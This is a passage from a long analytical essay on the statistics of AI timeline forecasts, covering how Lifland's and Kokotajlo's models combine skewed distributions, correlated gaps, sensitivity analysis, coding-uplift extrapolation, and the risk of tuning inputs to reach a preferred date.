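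Wider ranges can also pull the median earlier when a model mixes fast and slow scenarios. In Lifland's April time-horizon model, superexponential growth and steady doubling each had a 45% probability. As a reader of the forecast pointed out, the superexponential runs nearly all finish first. If they all did, reaching the overall median would take another 5 percentage points from the steady runs, which puts it at their 11th percentile. Widening the range of the steady runs around the same median moves that 11th percentile earlier, and the overall median moves with it. The runs overlap in practice, which weakens the effect.

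### Adding the gaps together

The medians of Lifland's six directly estimated gaps add up to about 24.5 months. Their means, from the formula above, are 8.0 months for engineering complexity, 20.7 for feedback loops, 2.0 for parallel projects, 2.8 for specialisation, 21.7 for cost and speed, and 13.2 for everything else, or about 68 months in total. The mean of a sum always equals the sum of the means, which is not generally true of medians.

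Suppose a project has two steps, each equally likely to take 1, 6 or 36 months. Each has a median of 6, so the medians add up to 12. If the steps are unrelated, the nine equally likely totals are 2, 7, 7, 12, 37, 37, 42, 42 and 72, and the median is 37. The total is long whenever either step is long, because the other step cannot take less than zero time to make up for it. If both steps always take the same time, the only possible totals are 2, 12 and 72, and the median is 12. The mean is about 29 months in both cases.

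Real gaps can take many more than three values, so the effect is milder, but the same rule holds. For lognormal gaps, the median of the total equals the sum of the medians only when the gaps are perfectly correlated, and it is higher with any weaker correlation.

Lifland and Jurkovic set the correlation at 0.7. In each run, the simulation draws correlated values from a bell curve, converts each into a percentile and finds the gap length at that percentile. The table shows the approximate total of Lifland's six gaps under three assumptions.

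| Correlation between gaps | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 43 | 125 | 68 |
| 0.7, as in the forecast | 6 | 30 | 150 | 68 |
| Perfect | 4 | 25 | 151 | 68 |

*Approximate total of Lifland's six gaps, in months at the 2024 pace.*

Correlation makes very short and very long totals more common because the gaps tend to be short together or long together. Choosing a correlation of 0.7 instead of zero also lowers the median total by about 13 months and makes a very early date much more plausible. At 0.7, one run in ten crosses all six gaps within about half a year, which would be rare if the gaps were independent. The difference in calendar time is smaller because AI is already speeding up research by the time the simulation reaches these gaps.

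The forecasters explained why they expected a positive correlation, but gave no reason for choosing 0.7. With a correlation ρ of this type, the probability that two gaps fall on the same side of their medians, both longer than expected or both shorter, is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. That is 75% at 0.7 and 50% with no correlation. So if engineering complexity takes longer than Lifland's median, his forecast implies a 75% chance that feedback loops will too. That seems reasonable if both depend mainly on how well AI learns to reason about large problems, but too high if one depends on training data and the other on the price of chips.

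### Early modes and very late tails

The skew in the gaps also skews the dates. In his May 2025 revision, Lifland published both the most likely year and the median year for each version of his model.

| Lifland's model | Most likely year | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension, April | 2026 | August 2027 | 2039 |
| Time-horizon extension, May | 2027 | February 2029 | 2052 |
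| Benchmarks-and-gaps, April | 2027 | December 2028 | after 2050 |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps, May | 2027 and 2028 about equal | March 2030 | 2095 |

The most likely year comes before the median because fast runs bunch together and slow runs spread out. If 40% of runs finish within three years and the other 60% are scattered over the following sixty, the most common finishing year will be among the first three, even though most runs finish later. The model's structure adds to this effect. A run with short gaps reaches strong AI assistance sooner, which shortens it further, while a run with long gaps continues into the late 2020s and beyond, when the forecasters assumed computing power and research staff would grow more slowly, which lengthens it.

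A revision can also change the two statistics by different amounts. The May revision moved the median of the benchmarks-and-gaps model by 15 months, but the most likely year only changed from 2027 to a tie between 2027 and 2028. A forecast's most likely year can therefore stay the same even when an early arrival becomes much less likely.

In the AXRP interview, Lifland said the scenario was meant to show the most likely timeline, though one could debate whether that meant the median or the mode. The two would be the same in a symmetrical distribution, but here they differ. The revised models gave a probability of about 25% to 40% for a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, so a reader who hears that 2027 is the most likely year might wrongly assume at least even odds by then.

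A rough calculation with Lifland's April inputs shows how the 90th percentile can get so late. If every gap is at the top of its interval, the six gaps take 151 months and the time-horizon gap takes 144, for a total of 295 months, or almost 25 years at the 2024 pace. Counting from January 2031, the latest date in his interval for RE-Bench saturation, gives 2055. If the model's slowdowns in computing power and human research halved the pace of progress throughout, the gaps would take 49 years, until about 2080. AI assistance brings the date forward again, but the May revision weakened this effect by increasing diminishing returns to research.

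The model produces the year 2095 when several pessimistic draws coincide and it extends its assumptions about spending and staffing decades beyond the period they were made for, so the date does not reflect any view about the 2090s. Lifland seems to have treated this end of the distribution as approximate, since four days after publication he changed the 90th percentile of his all-things-considered forecast from 2050 to "after 2050".

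The long tail also affects how a forecast should change with new evidence. A reader of the December 2025 model asked whether another year of data would reduce the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project replied that it should on average, but not in every case. If progress is fast, the range narrows. If progress is slow, probability shifts into the long tail, where it is spread over more years, partly because computing power and staff grow more slowly then, and the forecasters could become less certain of the date.

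### Multiplying best guesses

Adding up the median length of each gap gives a total that is too short. When factors are multiplied, using a single best guess for each can make the result look too large. The Drake equation, for example, estimates how many civilisations in our galaxy we could detect by multiplying seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to how long a civilisation stays detectable. Many authors used one best guess per factor and got a large number. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between that expectation and our not having seen any other civilisation.

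Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argued that the paradox comes from multiplying single best guesses. Their simplest example multiplies nine factors to get the chance of intelligent life at each star, with each factor equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. Across 100 billion stars, that gives about 100 with intelligent life and a 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ chance that the galaxy is empty. When a computer instead draws each factor at random from its range and multiplies the draws, the galaxy is empty 21.45% of the time.

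The average of the product is still one in a billion, the same as the best guesses give. But much of that average comes from a few runs in which all nine factors are fairly high. The median run gives about one in eleven billion, and a few low factors together are enough to leave the galaxy empty.

They then applied the method to the real equation. The mean number of detectable civilisations was 27 million, but the median was 0.32. They put the probability that we are alone in the galaxy at 52%, before taking into account that we have detected no other civilisations. Drawing at random from other authors' published estimates for each factor gave a mean of 53 million, a median of 100 and a 30% probability of being alone.

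A product is sensitive to very small inputs, and a sum to very large ones. One very small factor is enough for a model to predict an empty galaxy, and one very long gap is enough to push the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder back by a decade. A calculation that uses only central values leaves out these outcomes.

The paper also shows how much a wide range can affect a result. Most of its result comes from one factor, the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins. Sandberg and colleagues gave the rate behind it a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Even with every other factor at its most optimistic published value, this range gave a 41% probability that we are alone. They defended the width with evidence about the chemistry of early life, and they set the median at one start of life per planet, which works against their conclusion. But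 anyone who thinks this evidence justifies a much narrower range will find a populated galaxy far more likely. A wide range needs reasons just as a point estimate does, because it gives extreme values a substantial probability.

### Better ways to turn a guess into a distribution

The simplest improvement is to ask for the median as a separate judgement. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a procedure for collecting expert judgements, does this. As O'Hagan describes it, each expert first writes down a range wide enough that a true value outside it would be very surprising. The person running the session tests the range by asking the expert to imagine a report that the value lies just outside it. If the expert would believe the report, the range is too narrow. The expert then gives a median, followed by the quartiles, the values that divide each half into two equally likely parts.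 The wide range gets the expert to think about extremes early, but the median and quartiles determine the distribution.

If Lifland had recorded a median of 9.3 months for cost and speed, widening the ends would not have changed it. A modeller could build a distribution around that median by joining halves of two different lognormals, with the lower half wider than the upper. With ends at 1.2 and 48 months, the mean would be about 21 months, almost the same as in the second widening. The curve would be less elegant because it has a step at the median, but it would represent what the forecaster meant.

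The main drawback of a careful procedure is the time it takes. In the project that O'Hagan describes, five experts spent a day producing three distributions for future rates of long-term illness, including a morning of training and practice. The 2025 forecast had seven gaps and many other inputs. For cases like this, he suggests first making a quick estimate and a rough spread for every quantity, then using a careful procedure for the few that change the result.

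Three judgements still do not determine the shape of a distribution. In an example from the guide *Getting Started with SHELF*, two experts agree that a candidate's share of the vote is equally likely to be below 25%, between 25% and 30%, between 30% and 40%, or above 40%. The software then fits several standard shapes to those three figures.

| Shape | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
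| Normal | 12.5% | 50.4% |
| Student's t | 7.5% | 55.1% |
| Beta | 15.2% | 51.2% |
| Gamma | 16.2% | 53.2% |
| Lognormal | 17.3% | 55.3% |
| Log-Student's t | 14.8% | 64.1% |

All six distributions put the probability of a share below 40% at about 77%, so they hardly differ in the region the experts considered. In the tails, however, one puts the 95th percentile at 50% and another at 64%. In an AI timeline forecast, the tails determine the answers people most want, such as the chance of a superhuman coder within two years or of none by 2050.

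O'Hagan thinks it unwise to base a distribution on 5th and 95th percentiles, because people judge small probabilities badly. Quartiles are easier to judge, but the tails then depend on which shape of distribution the forecaster chooses. An 80% interval is a compromise that has some of both problems. A sensible check is to fit two or three shapes to the same judgements and see whether the final date changes. If it does, the forecaster has to think about the tail directly.

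The right tail of a lognormal may also be too thin. For the time horizon a superhuman coder needs on real work, Lifland gave 6 months, with an interval from 1 week to 12 years, and wrote that he would ideally like "an even fatter right tail than a lognormal". He kept the lognormal because he expected growth to be superexponential by the point where horizons reached years, so a longer horizon would take little extra time to reach. The log-Student's t in the table has the thicker tail he wanted, but its mean is infinite because extremely long values are common enough to dominate the average. A forecaster who uses it should report the median and other percentiles, which still work normally.

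A mixture makes the reason for a long tail explicit. A forecaster might give 85% probability to the gap being an ordinary engineering problem that takes a few months, and 15% to it needing a new idea that could take ten years. Readers can dispute the 15% more easily than a value of σ. A mixture can also combine the forecasts of people who disagree. In the SHELF guide, one expert gives a 75% probability to a vote share of 35% or less and another gives 50%. Averaging the probabilities gives 62.5% and keeps both experts' tails. But the weights are also guesses, and a small change to the weight on a ten-year delay can move the 90th percentile by years.

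Sometimes the tail contains values that cannot occur. Civilisations cannot have lasted longer than the galaxy has existed, so Sandberg and colleagues cut off civilisations' lifetimes at 10 billion years. For the speedup from a superhuman coder, Lifland and Jurkovic applied the lognormal to the amount above 1, because a multiplier below 1 would mean that the AI slowed research down. The experts in O'Hagan's illness project chose a lognormal shifted to start at −2%, which gave no probability to a larger fall in the rate of illness. They knew that a larger fall was possible but thought it unlikely enough to ignore.

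Cutting off a tail changes the mean much more than the median. If a modeller discards every feedback-loops draw longer than ten years, they lose fewer than 3% of the draws. The median falls from 6 months to 5.7, but the mean falls from 21 months to 13. A limit is easy to defend when physics or logic sets it, but no such limit exists for how long an AI company might need to solve a problem, so a ten-year cut-off would be another guess.

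Correlation is the hardest part to get from experts. O'Hagan writes that almost no research shows which questions about two uncertain quantities people answer most reliably. In SHELF, experts estimate the chance that both quantities will fall on the same side of their medians, which is the question applied to the 0.7 above, and the SHELF software converts their answers into a joint distribution. With three or more quantities, the answers can contradict one another. O'Hagan considers the approach unreliable beyond four or five dependent quantities, and the 2025 forecast had seven gaps. Using one correlation for every pair avoids contradictions, but it assumes that parallel projects and chip prices are as strongly correlated as large codebases and vague instructions.

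He prefers to redefine the quantities so that they are independent. For the gaps, a modeller could use one input for how hard AI progress turns out to be in general, and another for each gap's difficulty relative to that. The forecaster could then consider each input on its own, and anyone who disagreed about the general difficulty could change one number. This would take slightly more work, because the forecaster would make seven unrelated guesses instead of six related ones.

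AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving at least two points on a forecast's distribution, rather than only the year with a 50% chance. A fair summary of Lifland's revised benchmarks-and-gaps model would be that a superhuman coder was most likely to arrive in 2027 or 2028, had an even chance of arriving by March 2030, and had a 10% chance of not arriving before 2095. A graph can show more. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) plots how the median year changes with each input while the model still draws the others from their distributions. A reader who disagrees with one guess can see its effect without treating the others as certain.

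## Which guesses decide the forecast, and the risk of choosing the answer

Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs to see how much the result changes. It helps forecasters find the guesses that deserve more work, and helps readers find the ones worth disputing. An input with a wide range may still have little effect on the result, depending on how the model uses it.

### Changing one input at a time

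You can test Lifland's time-horizon model by hand if you leave out the speedup from AI research assistance and the two small adjustments. The date then depends on the horizon a superhuman coder needs, how long each doubling takes, and whether later doublings take less time. Each row of the table moves one input from the bottom to the top of Lifland's interval and keeps the other at its median.

| Input changed | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
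|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 37 |
| Required horizon, 1 month to 1,200 years | 42 to 104 | 28 to 41 |
| Doubling time, 2.5 to 9 months | 41 to 147 | 21 to 74 |

*Months from March 2025 until AI reaches the required horizon.*

The doubling time moves the forecast date more than the horizon does, even though its interval spans a factor of only 3.6 and the horizon's spans a factor of 14,400. This is because the model converts the horizon into a number of doublings, and a horizon a thousand times longer takes only ten more. For the same reason, Lifland's and Jurkovic's dates were only 28 months apart under steady doubling, although their horizons differed eightyfold.

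The inputs also interact. Moving the required horizon across its whole interval changes the date by 62 months if the doubling time stays constant, but by only 13 months if it keeps getting shorter. The dispute about the horizon therefore matters little to someone who expects acceleration.

Judging the effect of some inputs requires running the full simulation. The physicist who criticised the forecast compared Lifland's April benchmarks-and-gaps results with and without AI speeding up research. Without the speedup, the median was four years later but the most likely year barely changed, so a reader who looked only at the peak of the graph would have thought this input hardly mattered.

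### Changing all the inputs together

Testing one input at a time leaves most combinations untested. Suppose a model has ten inputs, each scaled to run from −1 to 1. The possible combinations fill a ten-dimensional cube. Tests that move one input at a time from the centre all stay inside the largest ball that fits in the cube, and that ball takes up about 0.25% of the cube's volume. Andrea Saltelli, who has written widely on sensitivity analysis, uses this geometry to argue for moving all the inputs at once.

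The method he recommends divides up the variance of the result, which is its average squared distance from the mean. The share of an input X in the variance of a result Y is:

Var(E[Y | X]) ÷ Var(Y)

An input X's share of the forecast's variance is the fraction that would disappear, on average, if the forecaster learned the true value of X. To calculate it, you fix X at one value and average the result over all the other inputs. You repeat this for every value of X and measure how much the averages vary.

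Under steady doubling, Lifland's result is the number of doublings, n, multiplied by the time per doubling, d. If the two are independent, the variance has three parts:

Var(nd) = E[n]² Var(d) + E[d]² Var(n) + Var(n) Var(d)

Lifland's intervals imply a mean of 16.3 and a standard deviation of 5.4 for n, the number of doublings, and a mean of 5.4 months and a standard deviation of 2.9 months for d, the doubling time. The doubling time then accounts for about 67% of the variance in the forecast and the required horizon for 26%. The remaining 7% comes from their interaction, since a slow doubling time adds more time when there are more doublings. A forecaster with limited time should therefore work on the doubling time first.

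These shares depend on the ranges the forecaster chose. An input with no range always has a share of zero, however much the result depends on it.

### A guess without a range

In the superexponential runs of the April 2025 forecast, each doubling took exactly 10% less time than the one before, and Lifland and Jurkovic gave no uncertainty range for that 10%.

This rule fixes a latest possible date. If the first doubling takes T₀ and each one is shorter by a fraction α, the doublings take T₀, T₀(1 − α), T₀(1 − α)² and so on. The time for n doublings is:

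T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) ÷ α

As n grows, (1 − α)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total time never exceeds T₀/α. With the forecast's medians, that limit is 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, so the formula reaches any horizon, however long, by December 2028. It gives no meaningful horizon for later dates, and when the physicist used it for 2030, he got a complex number. The simulation avoids this by stopping once it reaches the required horizon.

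The limit does not depend on the starting horizon. To test this, a Reddit user changed the start from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. That puts the start about 36 doublings lower, which adds more than 13 years under steady doubling but only 8 months under the 10% rule. The most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

Lifland replied that the test had changed one input that should not be changed alone. If doublings get easier as AI improves, a much weaker AI should start with a much longer doubling time. Under the forecast's own rule, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 16 years for its next doubling and about 159 years to reach 15 minutes. He is right about the test, but his reply does not justify the 10%, which heavily affects the forecast date.

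| Reduction per doubling | Months to Lifland's required horizon | Months to any horizon at all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | no limit |
| 5% | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 28 | 30 |
| 20% | 22 | 22.5 |

The forecasters had two main reasons for expecting acceleration. An AI that can plan a month's work, divide it up and notice its own mistakes already has most of the skills for two months' work. And an AI better than people at every task would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. Both reasons support some acceleration, but neither justifies the specific figure of 10%. The rule predicts that an AI would go from tasks of 1,000 work-years to tasks of 10,000 in about five weeks. The physicist asked what could cause this, since computing power, data and staff would hardly change in that time.

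Lifland accepted that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary. In December 2025 he checked it by estimating how hard doublings should be at various horizons, without looking at what his estimates implied for the formula. By these estimates, the formula sped up too much at short horizons compared with long ones. He found no better curve that was similarly simple, so he kept the original and lowered the median reduction to 8%.

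The input remained decisive in the next model. When a reader set it so that doublings never got easier, the model forecast the automated coder for 2042, compared with late 2030 under Lifland's own inputs.

### Model structure and input values

Lifland's May 2025 revision gave the 10% figure a range. He published the effect of each change in the revision on his medians.

| Change | Time-horizon extension | Benchmarks-and-gaps |
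|---|---|---|
| Better modelling of diminishing returns | +13 | +8 |
| Acceleration more likely to begin at longer horizons | +5 | −1 |
| Range for software's share of AI progress | +3 | +2 |
| Software's share raised from 50% to 55% | −1 | −3 |
| New schedule for growth in research staff | 0 | +4 |
| New schedule for growth in computing power | 0 | +2 |
| Range for the 10% shortening | +1 | +1 |
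| All changes together | +18 | +15 |

*Change in the median, in months.*

The effects of the individual changes add up to 21 and 13 months instead of 18 and 15, partly because the changes interact and partly because the simulation is noisy.

The shortening rate still matters, even though the last single change moved the medians by only a month. A range around 10% speeds up some runs and slows down others, so the median stays roughly where it was. Lowering the rate to 5% would add 14 months to a typical superexponential run. Adding a range to an input doesn't test the effect of moving its central value, so a forecaster needs to do both.

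The largest change corrected how the model calculated algorithmic progress. In the April version, AI assistance multiplied the pace of progress. In the May version, each doubling of cumulative research effort yields the same amount of progress. A field with 100 researcher-years behind it then needs another 100 for the next step, 200 for the one after and 400 after that. AI that makes a lab eight times as productive still speeds it up, but each step takes twice as much work as the last.

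The coding error had a similar origin. The model raised the speedup from AI assistance gradually, from about 1.1 at the start to 8.5 for a superhuman coder. At the halfway point, the code used the geometric mean of those two numbers, 3.06. Lifland had intended to take the geometric mean of only the parts above 1, which are 0.1 and 7.5, and then add 1 back, giving a speedup of 1.87. Since algorithms made up half of AI progress, the error raised the overall pace at that point from about 1.4 to 2.0 times the 2024 rate.

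The physicist exposed the problem by applying the formula to past years. It gave a multiplier of about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean AI tools were slowing researchers down, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that they sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%. The corrected code matches the past better, but Lifland called this partly luck because the team had not run the check before publishing.

Fixing the error added nine months. The fix and the May revision together moved Lifland's time-horizon median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Most of the 27-month shift came from correcting how the model worked. By contrast, Lifland's and Jurkovic's inputs both gave a 2027 median in the April version, even though their estimates of the required horizon differed by a factor of 80.

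Input values mattered more in the benchmarks-and-gaps model, where FutureSearch's longer gaps gave a median of 2032 and Jurkovic's gave 2027. They also mattered in earlier forecasts. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report estimated how much computing power an AGI would need and when AI companies could afford it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Davidson's added term for AI improving itself moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Cotra's premises held up well, but her date now looks about twenty years late. Updated inputs later moved Davidson's model by a similar amount.

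An interval around each input therefore covers only some of the ways a forecast can be wrong. Every run of the simulation uses the same structure, so the intervals do not widen if that structure is mistaken. A second model helps only if it uses different assumptions. Lifland and Jurkovic published two models, but both used the same formula for AI assistance, so both contained the error.

### Six curves through the same data

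The physicist drew six curves through METR's eleven measurements to show how little the data constrained the forecast. He endorsed none of them but thought there was an argument for each. The table shows when each curve reaches the horizons the forecasters required.

| Curve | Jurkovic's horizon | Lifland's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| April model with acceleration and AI assistance, Jurkovic's medians | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
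| Steady doubling at the 2024–25 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration, fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Steady doubling at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

The curves differ mainly because forecasters give different weight to the measurements. A forecaster who thinks a new training method changed the trend in 2024 can discount the early points, and one who thinks the recent speedup is temporary can discount the late ones. The physicist fitted two curves with three free parameters each, one following the shortening rule and one accelerating more gently. Both fitted the data almost equally well, but by 2030 the first reached an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

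Lifland liked the exercise but found the gentler curve less plausible than his own, another judgement that the eleven points cannot settle. No lab had reported a superhuman coder by December 2026, which weakens the case for the fastest curves.

New data have not ended the dispute, because forecasters also have to choose what to measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real, messy work. He reports that between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's trend predicts. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's report on Anthropic that AI's speedup of research was about five months ahead of the scenario. Both could be right, since AI can speed up a lab a great deal by doing many short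 tasks well. Forecasters who use either measure still have to guess how it relates to full automation.

### Whether the forecasters chose the answer

With so much freedom, forecasters could adjust their inputs until the model gave the date they already believed. One reader of the critique thought this had happened and described the technical details as free parameters tuned to support the forecasters' intuitions. The reader added that anyone who chooses a sensitive curve and its parameters by feel might as well draw the graph by hand.

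The order of events fits the charge. In the AXRP interview, Lifland said that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. The supporting forecast came later. The model was also easy to tune, since a forecaster could place the arrival of Lifland's required horizon almost anywhere from January 2027 to spring 2031 by varying only the shortening rate between zero and 20%.

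Forecasters can choose the answer without meaning to. If a first run gives a date that seems absurd, they look for a mistake, but they have less reason to look if the date seems reasonable. An error that moved the median nine months earlier remained in the published forecast. If it had pushed the median to 2060, it would probably have been caught before publication.

Lifland said he had tried not to tune the parameters to his beliefs but had probably done so implicitly to some extent. He agreed that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast.

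His defence was that the model had changed its builders' minds, which it could not have done if it had only repeated their beliefs. His own timelines became shorter while he worked on it, then somewhat longer after the May revision. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027, when the writing started, to 2028, in significant part because of the model. But a shift of about a year is small next to an interval that covers decades, and a model can slightly change a belief that it still depends on heavily.

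Another reader suggested treating the forecast as a check on the scenario. Kokotajlo and his colleagues had reasons to expect powerful AI soon, wrote down what that would look like and tested whether it required a sharp break from existing trends. This describes the process well, but such a check can only establish that 2027 is compatible with the data, not that it is more likely than 2031, because several of the six curves would pass too.

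### A better-defined input

The forecasters tried to reduce this freedom in 2026. In August, Lifland and colleagues listed two large weaknesses of the time-horizon method. Nobody knew which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagreed strongly about how much the trend would accelerate, which could change the forecast date enormously.

Their preferred alternative was coding uplift. An uplift of 2 means that programmers at AI companies work twice as fast with AI as without it, and an uplift of 1 means that AI does not help. The simplest version of the method assumes that the amount above 1 doubles at a steady rate. If U is the uplift today, A the uplift at which an automated coder arrives and D the doubling time, the wait is:

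D × log₂((A − 1) ÷ (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for the automated coder, and a doubling time of 5 months. The amount of uplift above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. With a start date of August 2026, the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

| Inputs | Months | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
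| Uplift today of 1.04 | 44 | spring 2030 |
| Uplift today of 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift of 32 needed | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift today of 4 and doubling time of 3.5 months | 9 | May 2027 |

The other values in the table come from the evidence Kokotajlo considered. A METR study found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4. The 32 is the median from the full AI Futures Model. Kokotajlo lowered it to 20 because companies can use AI for coding tasks even where it is less efficient than people.

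The method makes the target much less important. Raising it from 20 to 32 adds less than four months to the forecast, whereas under steady doubling, the disagreement between Lifland and Jurkovic about the required horizon shifted it by 28 months. Today's uplift now matters most, because the formula subtracts 1 from it. An uplift of 2 is 25 times as far above 1 as an uplift of 1.04, and this difference shifts the forecast by 23 months. This is still an improvement, since researchers can try to measure today's uplift.

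The doubling time is less certain than it looks. Anthropic's surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies that the amount above 1 doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the newest model in the survey, Claude Mythos Preview, was above the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo suspected that employees overestimate how much AI helps them. If they always overstate the amount above 1 by the same factor, the estimate of today's uplift is too high but the doubling time is right. He still chose 5 months, partly because Lifland and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought growth was slower.

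The full AI Futures Model uses uplift differently. The forecaster supplies today's uplift and its doubling time, and the model calculates how capable an automated coder must be. The forecaster no longer has to guess that target, but the answer depends on the model's assumption about how automation spreads from easy coding tasks to hard ones.

### Choosing inputs blind

The August forecasters also tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, but acknowledged that they might still have been biased towards their existing views. They reported that Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift inputs.

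Blinding of this kind makes tuning harder, but it works poorly for a simple model because anyone familiar with the subject can roughly estimate what a five-month doubling time implies. A forecaster who has spent years thinking about 2027 or 2030 knows which guesses lead to those dates. Kokotajlo said he had made guesses without doing the calculation in his head. The value of a forecast depends partly on this, but nobody else can check it.

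Physicists sometimes solve a similar problem by having a computer add a secret number to their data, which they remove only after settling the analysis. Forecasters could come close to this by publishing their inputs and code before the first run, then reporting that run alongside any later version. A second person could also collect each input separately, so that nobody sees all of them until the end. Neither procedure would make the guesses less uncertain, but readers could see how much the forecasters had changed after learning the answer.

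### Three anchors from one forecaster

The August forecast combined three ways of estimating how capable an automated coder must be, based on time horizon, uplift, and the annual revenue of the leading AI company. For the revenue method, Lifland and colleagues compared revenue with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that merges many benchmarks, and found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points. They then guessed the revenue a company would have when it developed an automated coder. Each forecaster weighted the three methods and combined the results.

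With Kokotajlo's inputs, the methods gave similar dates. He found this striking and became somewhat more confident. His fourth estimate used the team's judgment that reality was moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028.

The value of this agreement depends on how independent the methods are. If three estimates have equally large errors, with a correlation of ρ between any two, their average has (1 + 2ρ) ÷ 3 times the variance of a single estimate. At a correlation of 0.7, the figure Lifland and Jurkovic had used for their gaps, three estimates are equivalent to only 1.25 independent ones.

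The real correlation is unknown but probably high. One person chose the inputs to all three methods, with a date already in mind. The methods all use the same AI Futures Model, so they share its assumptions about computing power and AI speeding up research. They also depend on the progress of the same few companies. If Anthropic has an unusually good year, its revenue, coding uplift and models' time horizons will rise together.

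Comparing forecasters supports the same conclusion. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's August medians were 26 months apart, even though both combined the same three methods. At least for Kokotajlo, changing the method affected the forecast less than changing the forecaster would have. Agreement between several people who each used one method without seeing the others' results would have been stronger evidence.

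By November, METR's report had shown that the agreement did not protect against error. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI had already sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, an outcome that had a very low probability even in Kokotajlo's August distribution. They looked for the cause of the discrepancy in both the input values and the structure of the model but reached no strong conclusion.

As part of their response, they ran the old model many times with its original distributions and discarded every run that did not match the estimated speedup. The remaining runs had a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the median moved later, because runs that match both figures usually have slower growth.

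Filtering limits a forecaster's freedom to pick a convenient value, but fewer than 4% of Kokotajlo's original runs had such a large speedup, so the answer comes from the far tail of his distributions, which he had probably considered least. The target is also an estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by a pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

### Adjustments after the model

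After the simulation has finished, a forecaster also guesses how far the all-things-considered forecast should depart from the model output. No formula determines this.

In December 2025, Lifland moved his automated-coder median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. He also thought that a shortage of training data could slow progress, whereas the model assumes that data improve in proportion to algorithms.

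In August 2026, the model gave Halstead a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, which roughly doubled the chance of it arriving after January 2035. He saw reasons to expect faster progress, because early results suggested that AI had caught up with human experts in choosing good experiments, and he expected AI companies to spend more than the model assumed. But he also thought companies might be limited in how much coding they could hand over to AI that was capable but unreliable or badly aligned, and he allowed for problems that nobody had thought of. Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier and narrowed his range slightly, because his methods agreed.

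Listing these reasons lets readers dispute them one by one, and publishing the model output next to the final forecast shows the size of the adjustment. But these adjustments are tested even less than the inputs. Allowances for unknown mistakes also tend to make the date later, because forecasters assume that reality usually contains more obstacles than a model does. The November evidence showed that a model can also leave out things that speed progress up. In thezvi's view, many people who revised their forecasts that month were catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had already reported and should have done so months earlier.

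Both of Lifland's adjustments may also turn out to have moved the date in the wrong direction. He had been glad that he chose 2030 in April 2025 over the model's December 2028, but the forecasts of November 2026 imply that AI will automate coding in 2027. If it does, the closest of his 2025 results will be August 2027, which came from the uncorrected time-horizon model. That model contained the coding error and treated diminishing returns badly, so its date would be close only because those errors happened to offset others.

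## How accurate intuitive numbers have been

A forecast that gets the date right because its errors cancel out is poor evidence of good judgement. Many guesses about quantities that were later measured are better evidence. Psychologists have collected such guesses for decades, mostly about general knowledge. The record for AI is shorter, but it covers several numbers that forecasters still use.

### How often ranges contain the truth

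When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value, the range usually contains it only 30% to 60% of the time. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) reports these figures from earlier studies, including an early Harvard project described in Alpert and Raiffa's *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*. Most participants in such studies were students guessing facts they had no reason to know, such as how long an Asian elephant is pregnant.

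McKenzie and colleagues tested whether knowing a subject improves people's ranges, using 43 IT professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego. Everyone gave 90% ranges for 40 quantities, half about the IT industry and half about the university, so each group knew more about one half. The researchers told them to expect about four of the 40 ranges to miss the true value. Knowing the subject made almost no difference to how often the ranges contained the true value, because experts centred their ranges closer to it but also made them narrower. In a second experiment, people expected experts to be much less overconfident than novices.

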